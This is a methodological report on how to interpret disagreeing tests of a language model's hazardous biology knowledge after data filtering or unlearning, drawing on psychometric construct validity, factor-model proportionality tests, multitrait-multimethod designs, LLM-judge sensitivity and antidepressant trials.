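# Construct validity when measures of a dangerous AI capability disagree after an intervention

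## When tests of one dangerous capability disagree

Construct validity, a concept from psychological testing, is how well the evidence supports treating a test score as a measure of something that cannot be observed directly, such as anxiety or mathematical ability. Researchers who test large language models for dangerous capabilities face the same problem. Developers cannot directly observe how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon, so they ask it questions about a subject such as virology and treat the number of correct answers as a sign of that capability.

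The problem becomes pressing when a developer tries to make a model safer. Suppose a developer wants to limit a model's knowledge of hazardous biology, either by data filtering, which removes text on the subject before training begins, or by unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge the model already has. The developer then runs two tests of that knowledge, and one score falls by nearly half while the other hardly moves. It is unclear whether the developer can claim that the model is safer, that it is safer in some respects, or only that it does worse on one test. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports such a split. Filtering biology out of the training data lowered scores to the level of guessing in one question format, but in another format rival methods lowered scores more than filtering did.

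### Constructs, proxies and claims

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955), the classic statement of construct validity, defines a construct as an attribute that a tester supposes people have and expects to show in their test performance. In AI safety, the construct is the capability one wants to know about, and a proxy is an observable score that stands for it. An intervention is a deliberate change to a model or its training. The developer measures its effect by comparing the changed model with an untreated version.

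Cronbach and Meehl were concerned with cases that lack an adequate criterion, meaning an outcome that everyone accepts as the quality being measured. An employer who hires workers based on a block-handling test can later compare their scores with their work. A developer who uses a biology test to judge how dangerous a model is can't make a similar check, because nobody will stage a biological attack to find out whether the model helped.

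The evidence is therefore indirect, and how much the developer needs depends on the claim. In *Measurement to Meaning*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish claims about a criterion, which one can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which one cannot. "The treated model answers fewer of these questions correctly" is a claim about a criterion, and the score is enough to establish it. "The treated model has less hazardous knowledge" goes further, and "the treated model would be less use to an attacker" goes further still. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that a claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what the tester measured, and that a test too weak to support a broad claim may still support a narrow one. A developer with split results can still make the narrow claim about each test's scores, but developers run safety tests to support the broader claims.

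### What WMDP-Bio measures

Much of the research on removing hazardous knowledge relies on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. A consortium of academics and technical consultants wrote it, with members from the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI, SecureBio and several universities. The full benchmark has 4,157 questions, of which 1,520 concern biology and the rest cybersecurity and chemistry (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). The biology questions cover dual-use virology, the history of biological weapons, methods for reconstructing viruses, research that makes pathogens more transmissible or virulent, viral vectors (viruses that carry genes into cells), and knowledge that widens access to pathogens. A typical question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, which gene therapists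 also need to know.

The questions are deliberately harmless because a public list of dangerous ones would help attackers. The writers instead chose knowledge that is a precursor to, closely related to, or a component of dangerous knowledge. At least two experts from different organisations checked every question, and the team removed any that reviewers flagged as sensitive. The score is therefore a proxy for knowledge of more hazardous facts, which is itself a proxy for the ability to do harm.

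Li and colleagues checked whether accuracy on the public questions reflects knowledge of more hazardous facts. They had withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish, and they tested Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B on these before and after unlearning. Both times, accuracy on the private questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This evidence is useful but limited to two models and one unlearning method.

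The link from knowledge to harm is weaker. Li and colleagues say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge needed for malicious use, but a high-scoring model is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the facts into the steps for making a weapon. O'Brien and colleagues add that real capability in this area may require reasoning over images or using software tools, which WMDP-Bio does not test.

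When an ordinary model scores low, it is reasonable to infer that it lacks the knowledge, because its developer has done nothing to push the score down. That inference is much less secure after an intervention aimed at exactly this subject. Li and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that an unlearned model retains the hazardous knowledge but refuses to output it.

### Three question formats

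The same biology question can yield quite different scores depending on how the tester puts it.

WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test. The testing software shows the model a question with four options labelled A to D, and takes the letter that the model rates most probable as its answer. Random guessing scores 25%, but the options contain clues. O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest option scores 46%. They also gave three other models the options without the questions and discarded the items whose answers those models could guess, which left 868 questions.

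A cloze test measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options together, so the model cannot compare them. The software attaches each candidate answer to the question in turn, calculates how well the model predicts that text, corrects for length, and counts the best-predicted candidate as the model's choice. O'Brien and colleagues had 1,076 questions left after dropping those that make no sense in this form, such as any with "all of the above" among the answers.

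In an open-answer test, the model writes its own answer, and a person or another model grades it. For example, Li and colleagues used MT-Bench, a test of conversational ability graded by GPT-4, to check that unlearning had not damaged their models. Open-answer tests have no answer options for the model to exploit, but the score depends on the model's fluency, its willingness to answer, and what the judge rewards.

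Cloze, multiple-choice and open-answer tests of the same facts make different demands. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, called every test a "trait-method unit" because its score reflects both the trait under study and the procedure for measuring it. To distinguish the two, they proposed using convergent and discriminant evidence. Convergent evidence is agreement between tests of the same construct that use independent methods. Discriminant evidence is a lack of close agreement between a test and measures of something else, such as general fluency.

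Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability (steady results), and only agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. By this standard, the check with the 122 private questions is closer to a test of reliability. Both question sets used the same four-option format, so a change in how a model handles options would have moved both scores together.

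### What should happen when the capability changes

Scores on two tests may be correlated across models even if the tests measure largely different things, because larger models tend to do better than smaller ones at nearly everything. In *The Concept of Validity*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) set a stricter condition than correlation. They define a test as valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and variation in it causes variation in the test's outcomes. They therefore direct validation research at how the attribute affects the score, rather than at how the attribute relates to other attributes.

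Not everyone uses the word this way. Cronbach and Meehl held that one validates an inference drawn from a test rather than the test itself, and professional bodies in educational and psychological testing still take a view close to theirs. But the causal definition has a practical advantage for the developer with two conflicting scores, because an intervention is an attempt to change the attribute. If filtering lowered the capability, every valid test of that capability should show the change unless something prevents it.

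The definition also shows two ways the expectation can fail. First, "hazardous biological capability" may be a loose name for several abilities rather than a single attribute. Second, under the definition, variation in the attribute must change the score, but other causes can change it too. So even on a valid test, a lower score doesn't by itself show that the capability has fallen.

### One split, three explanations

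The scores in the table below are invented. In every row, the developer sees the same large drop on a multiple-choice test after an intervention and almost no drop on an open-answer test, and the rows differ only in what caused these results.

| Explanation | Multiple-choice score (invented) | Open-answer score (invented) | What happened, unknown to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct capabilities | 70% → 40% | 32% → 30% | The model lost much of its factual recall. It kept its skill at troubleshooting experiments, on which the open-answer questions mostly depend. |
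| Measure-specific effect | 70% → 40% | 32% → 30% | The model lost no biology. It became worse at matching an answer to its letter. |
| Measurement failure | 70% → 40% | 32% → 30% | The model lost much of its knowledge and skill alike. The judge gives about 30% to any fluent reply, so the open-answer score had no room to fall. |

On the distinct-capabilities reading, the proxies disagree because they track different capabilities, and the intervention changed only some of them. Psychologists have often found that a test that seemed to measure one ability measured two. Cronbach and Meehl cite a Navy aptitude test that turned out to draw on both spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. On this reading, the intervention has made the model partly safer, and how much that helps depends on which ability an attacker lacks. Removing facts from the model is a real obstacle to an attacker who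 cannot find them elsewhere, but it matters less if the attacker can find them in a library and mainly needs help when an experiment fails. In either case, the developer should report two results and stop describing them as one capability.

On the measure-specific reading, the proxies disagree because the intervention changed a score through something other than the capability. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of coaching for school tests, which they take from the psychologist Harold Gulliksen. The test has some validity as a measure of intellectual functioning if coaching improves a pupil's schoolwork as well as the score, but it is a poor measure if coaching improves only test-taking. An intervention on a model can do the reverse of coaching by making the model bad at the test while leaving its knowledge of biology intact. The developer then has a lower score for a model as dangerous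 as before, which is worse than having no score because someone may act on it. Conversely, an intervention that removes knowledge while improving the model's guessing would keep the score up and hide a real gain in safety.

Measurement failure is disagreement caused by noise, chance-level floors, ceilings, unequal scales or broken output. A developer who takes 25% as the floor of WMDP-Bio will read a score of 46% as surviving knowledge, even though always choosing the longest answer would produce the same score. Broken output can also mislead. When Li and colleagues applied an earlier unlearning method, LLMU, to Zephyr-7B, the model's MT-Bench score fell from 7.33 to 1.00, but its accuracy on WMDP-Bio fell only from 65.5% to 59.5%. The model would have scored near zero on a written biology exam, whatever knowledge it retained. A failed test can't support a conclusion that the model is safe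 or unsafe, so the developer has to repair or replace it before arguing about capabilities. In the invented example, repairing the test would give a more reassuring result, because the model has lost more than the open-answer score shows.

### Choosing between the explanations

The two scores alone cannot show which explanation is right. Cronbach and Meehl observed that when two tests that should agree do not, the fault may lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the disagreement does not show which. They listed three ways to read a failed prediction, which are close to the three explanations above: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was a bad test of the prediction.

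They describe an early case involving the psychologist Stanley Porteus, who had devised a maze test. Patients who had undergone brain surgery did worse on his mazes but no worse on conventional verbal tests, and he argued that the maze was therefore the better measure of planfulness. His argument assumed that the surgery had damaged planfulness, which the scores alone could not show. The surgery might merely have made the patients clumsy with a pencil. Developers who try to remove hazardous knowledge from a model face the same problem. They want the tests to show whether the intervention worked, but to know which test to believe, they must already have some idea of what the intervention did. They therefore need another kind of evidence, for instance from retraining the model briefly to see whether the knowledge comes back too quickly to have been removed.

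When tests disagree after an intervention, a developer may be tempted to decide that the test whose score did not change was measuring something else. Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to divide a construct in two after a surprising result, but required them to test the new version on fresh data, normally before publication. They were stricter with people who use tests to make decisions. They put the burden of proof on the test and said that, until the evidence is in, its users have no justification for basing a final decision on it. Releasing a model's weights is a final decision because nobody can recall them.

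Two tests may also seem to disagree when both are working properly, because tests differ in their loading, which is how strongly a test's score responds to a change in the underlying capability. If a multiple-choice test has a high loading and an open-answer test has a low one, the same loss of capability will lower the multiple-choice score a lot and the open-answer score a little. Unequal falls count as a disagreement only when their ratio differs from the ratio of the loadings. A proportionality test checks for this difference.

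## What a single underlying capability predicts

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt had psychological questionnaires in mind when they proved the theorem behind the proportionality test (*A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor model*, 2020). A developer whose measures disagree after an intervention can also use the test, but its assumptions suit surveys of thousands of people better than comparisons of a few language models.

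### The factor model

Psychologists usually express the idea of one attribute behind several tests as a factor model. For test number i,

Xᵢ = λᵢC + eᵢ

Here Xᵢ is the score, C is the capability, and λᵢ is the test's loading. The error eᵢ covers everything else that affects the score, such as lucky guesses, an awkwardly worded question or a lenient judge. The model assumes that the errors average zero and are unrelated to C. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) presents this model as the simplest mathematical expression of convergent and discriminant validity.

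Nobody can observe C, so it has no natural unit. A common solution is to rescale C and each test score to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across a set of models. A loading is then the correlation between a test and the capability, and an effect of −0.40 is a fall of 0.4 standard deviations. Both groups have to be rescaled with the untreated models' mean and standard deviation, since rescaling each group separately would erase the difference between them. Fu and Green (2025), in *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes*, prefer to fix one test's loading at 1 and express the capability in that test's units, because a standard deviation depends on the sample. Two experiments with the same true effect can therefore produce different standardized effects merely because one had noisier measurements. The ratios used below are the same under either convention.

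If errors on different tests are independent, the scores of untreated models are correlated only because of C, and the covariance of tests i and j equals λᵢλⱼ. Three tests are enough to recover the loadings. For example, loadings of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7 produce correlations of 0.48 (tests 1 and 2), 0.56 (tests 1 and 3) and 0.42 (tests 2 and 3), and 0.48 × 0.56 ÷ 0.42 gives 0.64, the square of the first loading. With only two tests, the loadings can't be determined, because a correlation of 0.48 could come from 0.8 × 0.6 or 0.96 × 0.5. In practice, estimating the loadings requires scores from many models.

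### Why the effects must stand in proportion

The theorem also requires the assumption that the intervention affects the scores only through the capability, C. This means that once a model's C is known, knowing whether the model received the intervention does not help predict its scores. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt call a factor model "structural" when this holds and "basic" when it only fits the correlations among the tests. Fu and Green call a closely related assumption, that the intervention does not change the measurement errors, an exclusion restriction.

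The proof is short. Take all the models with some particular level of capability C. Their errors average zero, so their average score on test i is λᵢC, and by the assumption this is true of treated and untreated models alike. Now average over all the treated models, whatever their capability. Their mean score is λᵢ times their mean capability, and the same goes for the untreated models. Subtracting one from the other gives

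effect on test i = λᵢ × (mean C of treated models − mean C of untreated models)

The bracket is the change in capability, and it has no i in it. Dividing both sides by λᵢ therefore gives the same number for every test:

effect on test 1 ÷ λ₁ = effect on test 2 ÷ λ₂ = change in capability

The developer need not have assigned the treatment at random for this prediction to apply. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt point out that the proportions must hold for any variable that relates to the scores only through C. If the treated models are also larger than the untreated ones, the ratios still hold as long as size also affects the scores only through C. That is a strong assumption, because larger models are better at many things besides biology.

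In the invented example below, tests 1 and 2 are multiple-choice biology tests and test 3 is an open-answer test. A developer tries two interventions, A and B.

| Test | Loading | Effect of A | A ÷ loading | Effect of B | B ÷ loading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (multiple-choice) | 0.8 | −0.40 | −0.5 | −0.40 | −0.5 |
| 2 (multiple-choice) | 0.6 | −0.30 | −0.5 | −0.30 | −0.5 |
| 3 (open-answer) | 0.7 | −0.35 | −0.5 | −0.07 | −0.1 |

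Intervention A passes the proportionality test. Its three effects differ, but a loss of 0.5 standard deviations in one capability would produce all three. Intervention B fails because the first two tests imply a loss of 0.5 and the third implies a loss of 0.1. If an intervention changes scores on one test and has a true effect of zero on another, and both tests have loadings above zero, the structural model is false.

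Fu and Green derive the same check differently. They estimate each test's loading relative to the first test's in two ways, once from the treatment's effects and once from the correlations with a third test. For intervention B, the loading of test 3 relative to test 1 is 0.07 ÷ 0.40, or 0.175, when estimated from the effects, and 0.42 ÷ 0.48, or 0.875, when estimated from the correlations. A gap that wide means that at least one of two assumptions is wrong. The first estimate assumes that the treatment affects the scores only through the underlying capability, and the second also assumes that the tests' errors are independent.

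### Why a good fit is not enough

Researchers who build questionnaires commonly check whether one factor accounts for the correlations among the items. If it does, they add up the items and treat the total as a measure of one thing from then on. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt object that this fit is no evidence about whether an intervention acts on the underlying attribute or directly on some of the items. The original correlations would look the same in both cases.

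Suppose a researcher tests fifty untreated models of various sizes on three biology tests. The larger models do better on all of them, and a single factor fits the scores very well. A developer then applies an unlearning method that happens to damage the ability to match answers to letters. The multiple-choice scores collapse, while the open-answer score stays the same. The results from the fifty models did not reveal this possibility, because the ability to pick a letter had risen with knowledge of biology in all of them. An intervention can separate abilities that had always risen together. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt note that a single factor can even stop fitting well once enough of the models in later samples have been treated.

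A model can also fit the data very well when there is nothing to measure. *A valid and reliable measure of nothing* analyses people's answers to meaningless survey items. The common factor model fitted these answers very well, but comparing it with a rival model gave grounds for discarding it.

VanderWeele and Vansteelandt tried their test on the widely cited Satisfaction with Life Scale. People rate its five statements from 1 to 7, and a single factor accounts for much of the variation in their answers. When Kim and colleagues (2020) used the scale on 12,998 participants in the Health and Retirement Study, the most satisfied third had 0.74 times the least satisfied third's risk of dying within four years. Taken separately, four of the statements gave similar figures, between 0.72 and 0.85. The fifth, "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing", gave 0.98, almost no association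 with mortality.

The theorem covers any variable, including outcomes such as death. If a single underlying satisfaction linked the five statements to survival, the gaps between survivors and non-survivors on the five would have to match the loadings. Among the 12,135 people with complete records, the test statistic was 57.25, while a true structural model would give about 4 on average (p = 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹). A second version of the test, which avoids estimating loadings, used 10,362 people divided into four groups by survival and earlier exercise. Its statistic was 141.73, compared with an expected value of about 8. With that many people, a test can detect trivial departures from the model, so the tiny p-values are less persuasive than the fact that one of the five items had almost no relation to mortality.

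VanderWeele and Vansteelandt kept the scale as a useful summary of several things that matter to people, but gave up the claim that a single quantity behind the five answers is responsible for the causal effects. They also considered dropping the fifth statement, but warned that the other four might still differ in how they relate to some other outcome. The same warning applies to a developer who drops whichever test's score did not change after the intervention and then calls the remaining tests consistent.

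### What a failure leaves open

When intervention B fails the test, the developer can reject the combined claim that a single capability carried the whole effect and that all three tests respond to it linearly with the stated loadings. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt state that rejection does not establish what the true structure is. Each of the three explanations for a split can reproduce B's effects exactly (author's own calculation).

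On a measure-specific account, the capability fell by only 0.1, which lowered tests 1 and 2 by 0.08 and 0.06, and damage to the model's handling of answer options lowered them by a further 0.32 and 0.24. On a distinct-capabilities account, the multiple-choice tests draw on factual recall, which fell by 0.5, while the open-answer test draws on troubleshooting, which fell by 0.1. On a measurement-failure account, the capability fell by 0.5, which should have lowered test 3 by 0.35, but a lenient judge raised the score by 0.28.

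The reduction in danger is five times larger on the last account than on the first. Two of the three tests, 1 and 2, imply a loss of 0.5, but their agreement is weak evidence for that figure because they share a format.

A pass is also limited evidence, because an unlearning method that damaged a model generally could lower scores on three biology tests in roughly the right proportions without affecting biology specifically. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt would accept the structural model as a reasonable approximation only after many tests, with different outcomes and treatments, had failed to reject it.

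### Several interventions at once

Loadings are hard to estimate well, but a second theorem in the same paper makes them unnecessary. The effects can be arranged in a table with a row for each test and a column for each intervention. If there is only one capability, every entry is the test's loading multiplied by the intervention's effect on the capability. Such a table has rank one, meaning that its columns are all multiples of one another. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt prove that this product form is equivalent to the proportionality condition, so a developer can check whether the columns are multiples of one another without knowing any loadings.

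This check needs an untreated version of the model and at least two treated ones, because a single column of effects is always proportional to itself. With d tests and p groups of models (counting the untreated group), the number of independent conditions that the data could violate is (d − 1)(p − 2). In the most familiar situation, a developer has one untreated model, one treated model and two scores that disagree. The number of conditions is then zero, so the developer has nothing to test unless loadings are available from elsewhere. Adding a second intervention gives one condition, which is that the ratio between the effects on the two tests should be the same for both interventions.

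The results of interventions A and B are together inconsistent with a single underlying capability. Test 2 moved 0.75 times as far as test 1 under both interventions, but test 3 moved 0.875 times as far as test 1 under A and 0.175 times as far under B. No single set of loadings can produce both columns of the table, which therefore has rank two.

A second capability would explain this, because each entry would then be a sum of two products and the rank could rise to two. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt extend their result in this way to any number of underlying factors, and the data can still contradict such a model as long as there are more tests than factors. But a factor need not be a capability in the sense that matters for safety, since a test-taking skill that several tests share adds to the rank in the same way.

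The author constructed the next table, which gives two accounts of interventions A and B. Each cell lists a number for the first factor, then one for the second.

| | Account 1: biology; skill with answer options | Account 2: factual recall; troubleshooting |
|---|---|---|
| Loadings of test 1 | 0.8; 0.4 | 0.8; 0 |
| Loadings of test 2 | 0.6; 0.3 | 0.6; 0 |
| Loadings of test 3 | 0.7; 0 | 0; 0.7 |
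| Changes under A | −0.5; 0 | −0.5; −0.5 |
| Changes under B | −0.1; −0.8 | −0.5; −0.1 |

Both accounts reproduce all six effects exactly. For test 1 under B, account 1 gives 0.8 × −0.1 plus 0.4 × −0.8, and account 2 gives 0.8 × −0.5, both of which equal −0.40. Infinitely many other accounts also fit, because one can blend the two factors into new ones and adjust the changes to compensate. Adding interventions of unknown effect doesn't help the developer choose among these accounts. The rank sets a minimum number of separate routes from the interventions to the scores, but the developer must identify those routes by other means.

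### Crossing content with format

In the example, the two multiple-choice tests might differ from the open-answer test in content as well as format. Campbell and Fiske argued that separating a trait from the method used to measure it requires at least two traits and two methods, and they proposed measuring every trait by every method. Their smallest illustration uses H. S. Conrad's data on people's knowledge of mechanical and electrical facts. It has four tests, one verbal and one pictorial for each kind of knowledge.

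Tests of the same facts in different forms correlated at 0.61 and 0.51. Tests of different facts in the same form correlated slightly more strongly, at 0.63 and 0.64. Tests that shared neither still correlated at 0.49 and 0.45. The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that a general factor accounted for 61% of the systematic variation, the form of the questions for about 21% and their content for about 11%. Campbell and Fiske declined to interpret the general factor. It might have reflected experience in industrial workshops, which would teach people both kinds of fact. It might equally have reflected skill with the multiple-choice format and answer sheets that all four tests used, or differences in how hard people tried.

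Campbell and Fiske worked with correlations across people. This report adapts their design slightly to cover the effects of an intervention. Suppose the multiple-choice tests in the example measure factual recall and the open-answer test measures troubleshooting. Content and format then change together, so either could explain the split. To separate them, the developer writes the two missing tests, recall in open-answer form and troubleshooting in multiple-choice form, and measures the effect of intervention B on all four combinations. Each entry is an effect divided by the test's loading.

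| What intervention B damaged | Recall, multiple-choice | Recall, open-answer | Troubleshooting, multiple-choice | Troubleshooting, open-answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly recall | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Mainly skill with answer options | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Recall and option skill equally | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Something peculiar to the original multiple-choice tests | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

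The first and last columns, the only ones the developer had before, are the same in every row, so only the new columns distinguish the explanations. The bottom row could arise if the developer tuned an unlearning method against those questions, so that the model lost their answers and little else.

The design has the weakness that Campbell and Fiske saw in Conrad's data: anything that affects all four tests will look like capability. If an intervention made the model worse at reading long questions, every score would fall, and the developer would conclude that the model had lost its biology capability. Adding an unrelated subject such as history, again in both formats, would expose this problem because the history scores would fall too. It would not expose a habit of refusing questions about pathogens, because that habit would not affect the history scores.

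A developer can't usually assemble a crossed design from existing tests, because benchmark designers don't vary concept and method systematically and often leave the concept vague. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) therefore adapted Campbell and Fiske's reasoning in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, where they ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capability and safety. Among benchmarks labelled as testing reasoning, comprehension or refusal, sharing a score format was a stronger predictor that two benchmarks would rank the models alike (coefficient 0.275) than sharing a concept (0.138). When they reduced format to whether a language model graded the answers, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for concept fell to −0.058. One multiple-choice benchmark of refusal grouped with other multiple-choice benchmarks rather than with the other tests of refusal.

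These coefficients describe how models differ from one another, not how an intervention changes one model. The labels were also broad, so two benchmarks labelled "refusal" may have measured different things, which would make the effect of concept look weaker than it is. Still, when an open-answer test graded by a model disagrees with a multiple-choice test, the developer has good reason to suspect the difference in format before positing a second capability.

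### Control interventions

Another way to identify a second factor is to use a control intervention, whose effect on the capability is already known. A good test's score should change if the intervention changes the capability and stay the same if it doesn't. Medical researchers use placebos on the same principle. Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, describes how economists look for a law's "effect" in the years before the law existed. If they find one, something other than the law is producing it.

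*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures two properties of language models that grade text, so it bears directly on open-answer tests. Invariance is the probability that a judge's verdict stays the same after an edit that preserves what the judge is meant to assess. Sensitivity is the probability that the verdict changes after a minimal edit that changes the correct answer. The paper proves that neither property constrains the other. For example, a judge that always returns the same verdict has perfect invariance and no sensitivity. Because a judge that changes its verdict after every edit has perfect sensitivity, Chen and colleagues interpret a judge's sensitivity only if they have also measured its invariance.

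One experiment had seven model judges decide whether scientific claims in four domains went beyond their evidence. Human annotators determined which edits changed the correct answer, because using a model would have meant checking one model against another. With invariance held at 0.90 or above, the judges kept their verdict after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the edits that changed the correct answer. They were better at noticing when an edit extended a claim to more cases than when it made the claim stronger.

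The 31.9% figure does not carry over to biology tests, because grading overclaiming in science differs from grading troubleshooting in virology, but the same risk applies. If a judge misses most real declines in answer quality, the open-answer test loads weakly on the underlying capability, and an intervention that worked will appear to have done little. Getting the same score on a repeat test would not rule this out, because a judge that is insensitive to quality gives similar scores every time.

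A developer can apply both kinds of control to a whole test (the applications here are the author's own). Shuffling the answer options or rewording the questions should not change a biology score. Putting the relevant facts in the prompt should raise it, at least on recall questions. If the score stays flat even then, the test cannot show a loss of knowledge. Brief retraining after an intervention is a related control.

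Controls also solve the problem that algebra could not. Suppose the developer briefly trains the model on history questions with scrambled answer letters. Tests 1 and 2 fall by 0.16 and 0.12, and test 3 does not move. Under account 1, a loss of 0.4 in skill with answer options would produce exactly these changes. Under account 2, training on history questions would have had to erase facts about biology while sparing the ability to troubleshoot experiments, which is hard to believe. The developer can therefore treat the control's effects as the pattern of format damage and remove it from the results of intervention B. Subtracting twice the control's effects leaves −0.08, −0.06 and −0.07, and dividing these by the loadings gives −0.1 for every test. The model lost some biology capability, but much less than the multiple-choice scores suggested.

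All of this depends on the developer being right about what the control does. Scrambled history questions might have side effects. A control that shows no effect may also have been too weak to detect one. Coston makes a similar point about a statistical test of whether an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than one it should not predict, such as an applicant's race. If the test doesn't establish a difference, the result is inconclusive, because the test can miss a real difference.

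### Where the arithmetic misleads

The factor model assumes that equal losses of capability produce equal losses of score. Multiple-choice accuracy violates this assumption because it can't exceed 100% and levels off near the score for guessing. For example, accuracy on a four-option question might follow a standard S-shaped curve from 25% at very low capability to 100% at very high capability. Losing one unit of capability would then lower accuracy by about 11 percentage points for a strong model, 17 for a middling one and 5 for one already close to guessing (author's calculation). Two tests of different difficulty will therefore fail the proportionality test even when a single capability explains both scores.

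Fu and Green recommend adding up scores on many questions. In their simulations, which allowed for guessing, totals over 5, 10, 15 and 20 right-or-wrong questions came steadily closer to a straight line as questions were added. This works because scores on easy and hard questions level off at different levels of capability. More questions are needed if they share sources of error such as wording or format, so Fu and Green advise measuring the same thing in varied ways. Adding questions doesn't help once an intervention has pushed scores on the whole test down to chance, as data filtering did to the scores that O'Brien and colleagues reported in one format. The fall in score then gives only a lower limit on the loss of capability.

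An intervention may also change how capability turns into a score. For example, a treated model that has become terse might lose more marks for each gap in its knowledge than an untreated one. Fu and Green suggest checking for this by allowing the treated and untreated groups to have different loadings and seeing whether the fit improves markedly. This check requires enough treated models to estimate their loadings separately.

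Errors in the loadings can make an intervention fail the test even when it acts through a single capability. Intervention A acted through one capability and passed. But suppose that tests 1 and 2, both multiple-choice, share a source of error that raises their correlation from 0.48 to 0.58. A developer who assumes independent errors will now estimate the loadings as 0.88, 0.66 and 0.64 instead of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. The ratios become −0.45, −0.45 and −0.55, and a large enough sample would reject the single-capability model even though the intervention did act through one capability (author's own calculation). VanderWeele and Vansteelandt warn of this problem, which is one reason they developed the version of the test that needs no loadings. They also adjust the ordinary version for the uncertainty from estimating loadings on a limited sample, but that adjustment does not correct for shared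 errors.

AI developers are limited most by the number of models they have. VanderWeele and Vansteelandt had thousands of people, whereas a developer may have one filtered model and one unfiltered model. Testing those two models on thousands of questions can measure their scores very precisely, but it can't show how much two training runs of the same recipe would differ by chance. Suppose the developer trains several models of each kind, and each effect in the example has a standard error of 0.05. The gap under intervention B between a ratio of −0.5 on test 1 and −0.1 on test 3 is then about four times its own standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With standard errors of 0.2, the gap is about equal to its standard error, and the developer can conclude nothing from it (author's own calculation, assuming independent errors). When the one-factor model fails or there are too few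 AI models to test it, Fu and Green's fallback is to estimate the treatment's effect on each measure separately, which requires fewer assumptions.

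## Trials on people with several outcome measures

In medicine and education, a treatment often changes one measure of an outcome but not another. For example, a drug may relieve only some symptoms of an illness, or a course may raise marks on the researchers' own test but barely change marks on a national one. Because trials in these fields randomly assign hundreds or thousands of people to treatment, statisticians can estimate how much an effect varies between questions and how far that variation undermines the overall result.

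### Antidepressants, symptom by symptom

Researchers commonly judge antidepressants by the Hamilton Depression Rating Scale. A clinician rates 17 symptoms, including depressed mood, guilt, insomnia and weight loss, and adds up the ratings. *Item-Level Heterogeneous Treatment Effects of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors (SSRIs) on Depression* (Gilbert, Hieronymus and colleagues, 2024) analyses the separate ratings from 24 trials that compared SSRIs, a common class of antidepressant, with placebo. It includes only the 5,313 of 8,262 participants who had ratings after six weeks, so the results leave out people who gave up the treatment early.

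On the total score, patients on SSRIs ended 0.26 standard deviations better than patients on placebo, and the benefit did not clearly depend on how ill they were at the start. To look beneath the total, Gilbert and colleagues used an item response model, which predicts each answer from the person's level on the underlying trait and the properties of the question. For a symptom that is either present or absent, the model is

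log-odds that patient j has symptom i = θⱼ + bᵢ + ζᵢTⱼ

Here θⱼ is the patient's depression, bᵢ is higher for more common symptoms, and Tⱼ is 1 for patients on the drug and 0 for the others. The drug can change θⱼ, which moves every symptom, and it can also move symptom i by an extra amount ζᵢ. The extra amounts average zero, and their standard deviation shows how unevenly the drug acts. The conventional model sets every ζᵢ to zero, which amounts to the proportionality test's assumption that a treatment affects the scores only through the construct.

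The average effect was −0.204 on the log-odds scale, and the standard deviation of the effects across symptoms was 0.18. The effect averaged −0.376 on six symptoms (depressed mood, guilt, loss of interest in work and activities, slowed movement and thought, psychic anxiety, and general physical symptoms such as tiredness) and −0.111 on the other eleven. This split explained about half the variation. Psychiatrists had grouped the six into a shorter scale well before modern SSRIs came to market, so nobody chose them to make these drugs look good. Even so, a company that reported the shorter scale would show a larger effect from the same drug on the same patients.

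All three explanations for disagreement between measures are plausible here. "Depression" may be a loose name for several conditions, and SSRIs may relieve only some of them. In a commentary on *Consistent Superiority of Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors Over Placebo*, Fried, Boschloo and colleagues (2015) argue that psychiatry has learned little from studying whole disorders such as major depression.

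There is also a good case for a measure-specific effect. SSRIs can cause insomnia, poor appetite, stomach trouble and sexual problems, and the Hamilton scale counts all of these as symptoms of depression. A patient whose mood has recovered may still score badly because of the drug's side effects. In *Symptom-level effects of SSRIs in depression studies in a large-scale study programme*, Näslund (2023) lists this among the scale's main drawbacks. Other antidepressants, such as mirtazapine, make people sleepy and hungry, so the scale could overstate how well those drugs treat depression.

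Some disagreements may come only from how researchers turn ratings into a result. Trials often count a patient as a responder if the total score falls by half. *Impact of Chosen Cutoff on Response Rate Differences Between Selective Serotonin Reuptake Inhibitors and Placebo* describes an extreme case that critics have raised, in which every patient on the drug improves by 50% and every patient on placebo by 49%, so the response rates are 100% and 0%. A developer who reports only whether a model passed a danger threshold can also make a small difference look large.

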